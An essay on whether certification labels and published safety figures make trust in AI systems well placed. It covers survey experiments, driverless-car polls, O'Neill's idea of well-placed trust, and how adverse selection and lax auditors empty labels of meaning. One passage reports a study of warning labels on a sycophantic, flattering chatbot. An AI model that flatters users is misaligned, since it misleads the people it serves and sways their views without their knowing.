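A label is much easier to understand than a proof. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate, and then rated their trust again, assuming the systems had earned the label.

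Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. The true effect may be smaller, because the study had no control group and participants, who answered the same question before and after hearing about a label, could probably guess what the researchers expected.

The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but include no measure of how often the system's answers are right. Trust nevertheless rose most for uses such as diagnosis, where wrong answers do the most harm. The researchers also interviewed 12 people, some of whom warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 had understood the criterion "fair user interaction" as intended.

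More recent work shows that people readily follow a label when they have no other information to judge by. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people made-up smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a randomly assigned red, yellow or green label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher-rated labels more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded to the labels more strongly.

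The participants had no reason to suspect the labels, so it was sensible to follow them. The more revealing result is that they trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with yellow labels. If labels were voluntary, the maker of a product that would get a red label could therefore gain trust by not applying for one. Pfeuffer concludes that labels with several levels should be compulsory. Buyers might eventually learn to be wary of unlabelled products, though, and some experiments have found that seeing labelled systems lowers trust in unlabelled ones.

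Other studies have found no effect of labels. Tausch and colleagues mention one possible explanation, a "trust tipping point" above which a seal adds nothing because people already trust the product. The Swiss results loosely fit this explanation, since the label had more effect where initial trust was lower.

There is less evidence that labels change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, mentioned earlier, labels on a flattering chatbot changed people's opinion of it more than they changed its influence on them. Even the change of opinion was small. Among the 2,610 participants, the more explicit warnings lowered trust by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. A company or regulator that measures only what people say about a label is likely to overestimate its effect.

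### Safety figures for driverless cars

Waymo publishes detailed crash figures, yet 71 per cent of Americans are uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, according to Bishop. Many of them may never have seen the figures, so their discomfort doesn't show that the figures fail to persuade people. In a 2018 experiment by Emily Anania and colleagues, participants were more willing to ride in a driverless vehicle after receiving positive information about such vehicles, and less willing after negative information. This kind of experiment shows that people respond to good and bad news, but it doesn't test whether they can tell strong statistics from weak ones.

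Polls provide weaker evidence. In an Illinois survey described in Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026), the share of respondents with a very unfavourable view rose from 22 to 35 per cent after they heard that certain safety rules were not in place. Interest groups released the results, and no comparison group heard the other side. Still, the survey suggests that opinions can change in response to facts about rules as well as facts about crashes. In another survey, reported by AI Online, 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

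Some safeguards that people want already exist in part. In a campaign group's survey of three Texas cities, between 80 and 83 per cent of respondents wanted companies to have to report all collisions to the government, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Operators already have to report many of their crashes to the federal road safety agency. Respondents may have wanted a stricter rule, but many had probably never heard of the existing one.

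A good experiment would show people safety figures for an invented self-driving taxi company, randomly varying whether the figures are strong or weak and whether they are attributed to the company or an independent body. Participants would estimate the crash rate and choose whether to take a ride. If weak figures raised trust as much as strong ones, people would be responding to the presence of numbers rather than to what the numbers mean.

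### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

All these studies test whether evidence raises trust, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks raising trust is the wrong aim. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in a 2013 talk, she argued that people need well-placed trust, which goes to the trustworthy and is withheld from the rest. The clients of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, would have been better off trusting him less.

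O'Neill argues that to place trust well, a person has to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. One might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Anyone who wants to be trusted should therefore provide evidence that other people can assess, and leave the decision to them. Publishing a mass of data is not enough if nobody can make sense of it. Her example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them reason to believe it expects them to be satisfied.

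One argument is that lay people can't assess the evidence about an AI system and have to defer to institutions that can. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, and often irrational to insist on working everything out oneself. Schlicker and colleagues call this deference "trust by proxy". Scharowski and colleagues call certifiers "trust surrogates", because consumers come to trust the certifier instead of the AI.

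A patient can't check the technical evidence for a sepsis model, and no short course would enable her to. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people will either blindly accept or flatly reject a safe system that nobody understands. But passengers judge quite well whether to trust a lift without understanding its brakes, because they have seen lifts work safely for years and know that inspectors check them.

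People who defer still have to decide whom to defer to. Women who relied on the certificate for PIP's breast implants deferred to an institution that missed the fraud. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists signs that a lay person can use to choose between experts, including their track records, their interests and what other experts think of them. Without knowing anything about AI, a patient can ask who pays the assessor, whether it has ever rejected a product, and what it did the last time it made a mistake.

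O'Neill's argument therefore holds if lay people assess evidence about the institutions rather than the system. But a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious can't assess even that. For her sake, someone with the skill and a motive to find errors, such as an insurer or a rival research team, must be able to examine the technical evidence. Other people can then reasonably take some comfort if such critics have access and have found little wrong.

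### What makes a label informative

A label gives someone a reason to trust a product only if good products are more likely than bad ones to carry it. The arithmetic is simple:

odds that a labelled product is good = odds before seeing the label × (share of good products with the label ÷ share of bad products with the label)

Suppose that half of the products on a market are good, so the odds start out even.

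| | Good products with the label | Bad products with the label | Chance that a labelled product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The assessor fails most bad products** | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| **The assessor passes everyone, and nearly all makers apply** | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| **The assessor passes everyone, and makers of bad products apply twice as often** | 40% | 80% | 33% |

In the last case, buyers should trust labelled products less than unlabelled ones. Something similar happened with online privacy seals. Benjamin Edelman reported in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out.

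Even an honest label can mislead if people read too much into it. Tausch and colleagues describe research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal that covered an online shop's business and security practices. Customers who saw the seal also expected better products. Wording alone can have a similar effect. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an experiment in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgments of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

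A certifier must therefore be willing to refuse the label and should publish how many applicants fail. A low failure rate doesn't prove it is lax, since weak applicants may stay away, but a certifier that has never refused anyone has given the public no evidence that it can. It also helps if applicants can't shop around for an easier assessor. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. Interviewees' views were more mixed in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, although one wanted a central body so that not everyone could make up their own label.

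A label also has to be easy to withdraw. The Swiss label lasts for three years and includes two audits, but a software update can change a system overnight. Certifiers may also skip checks they have promised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had failed to conduct more than 1,000 annual reviews of sites that displayed its seal. For driverless cars, Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas has proposed a safety certification that keeps evaluating the vehicles' performance after deployment, according to Axios. A software label could go further and disappear from the screen as soon as the installed version differs from the one the assessor tested.

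Finally, a label should link to a page of evidence that states the exact claim, the version, the patients in the test, the date, the assessor and who paid. Few patients would read the page, but a journalist, a rival company or the hospital's safety officer might, and the assessor would know that. The page's first line should give the limits that matter most to users. A nurse on the maternity ward who scanned the sepsis tool's label would then learn within seconds that nobody had tested the tool on patients like hers.
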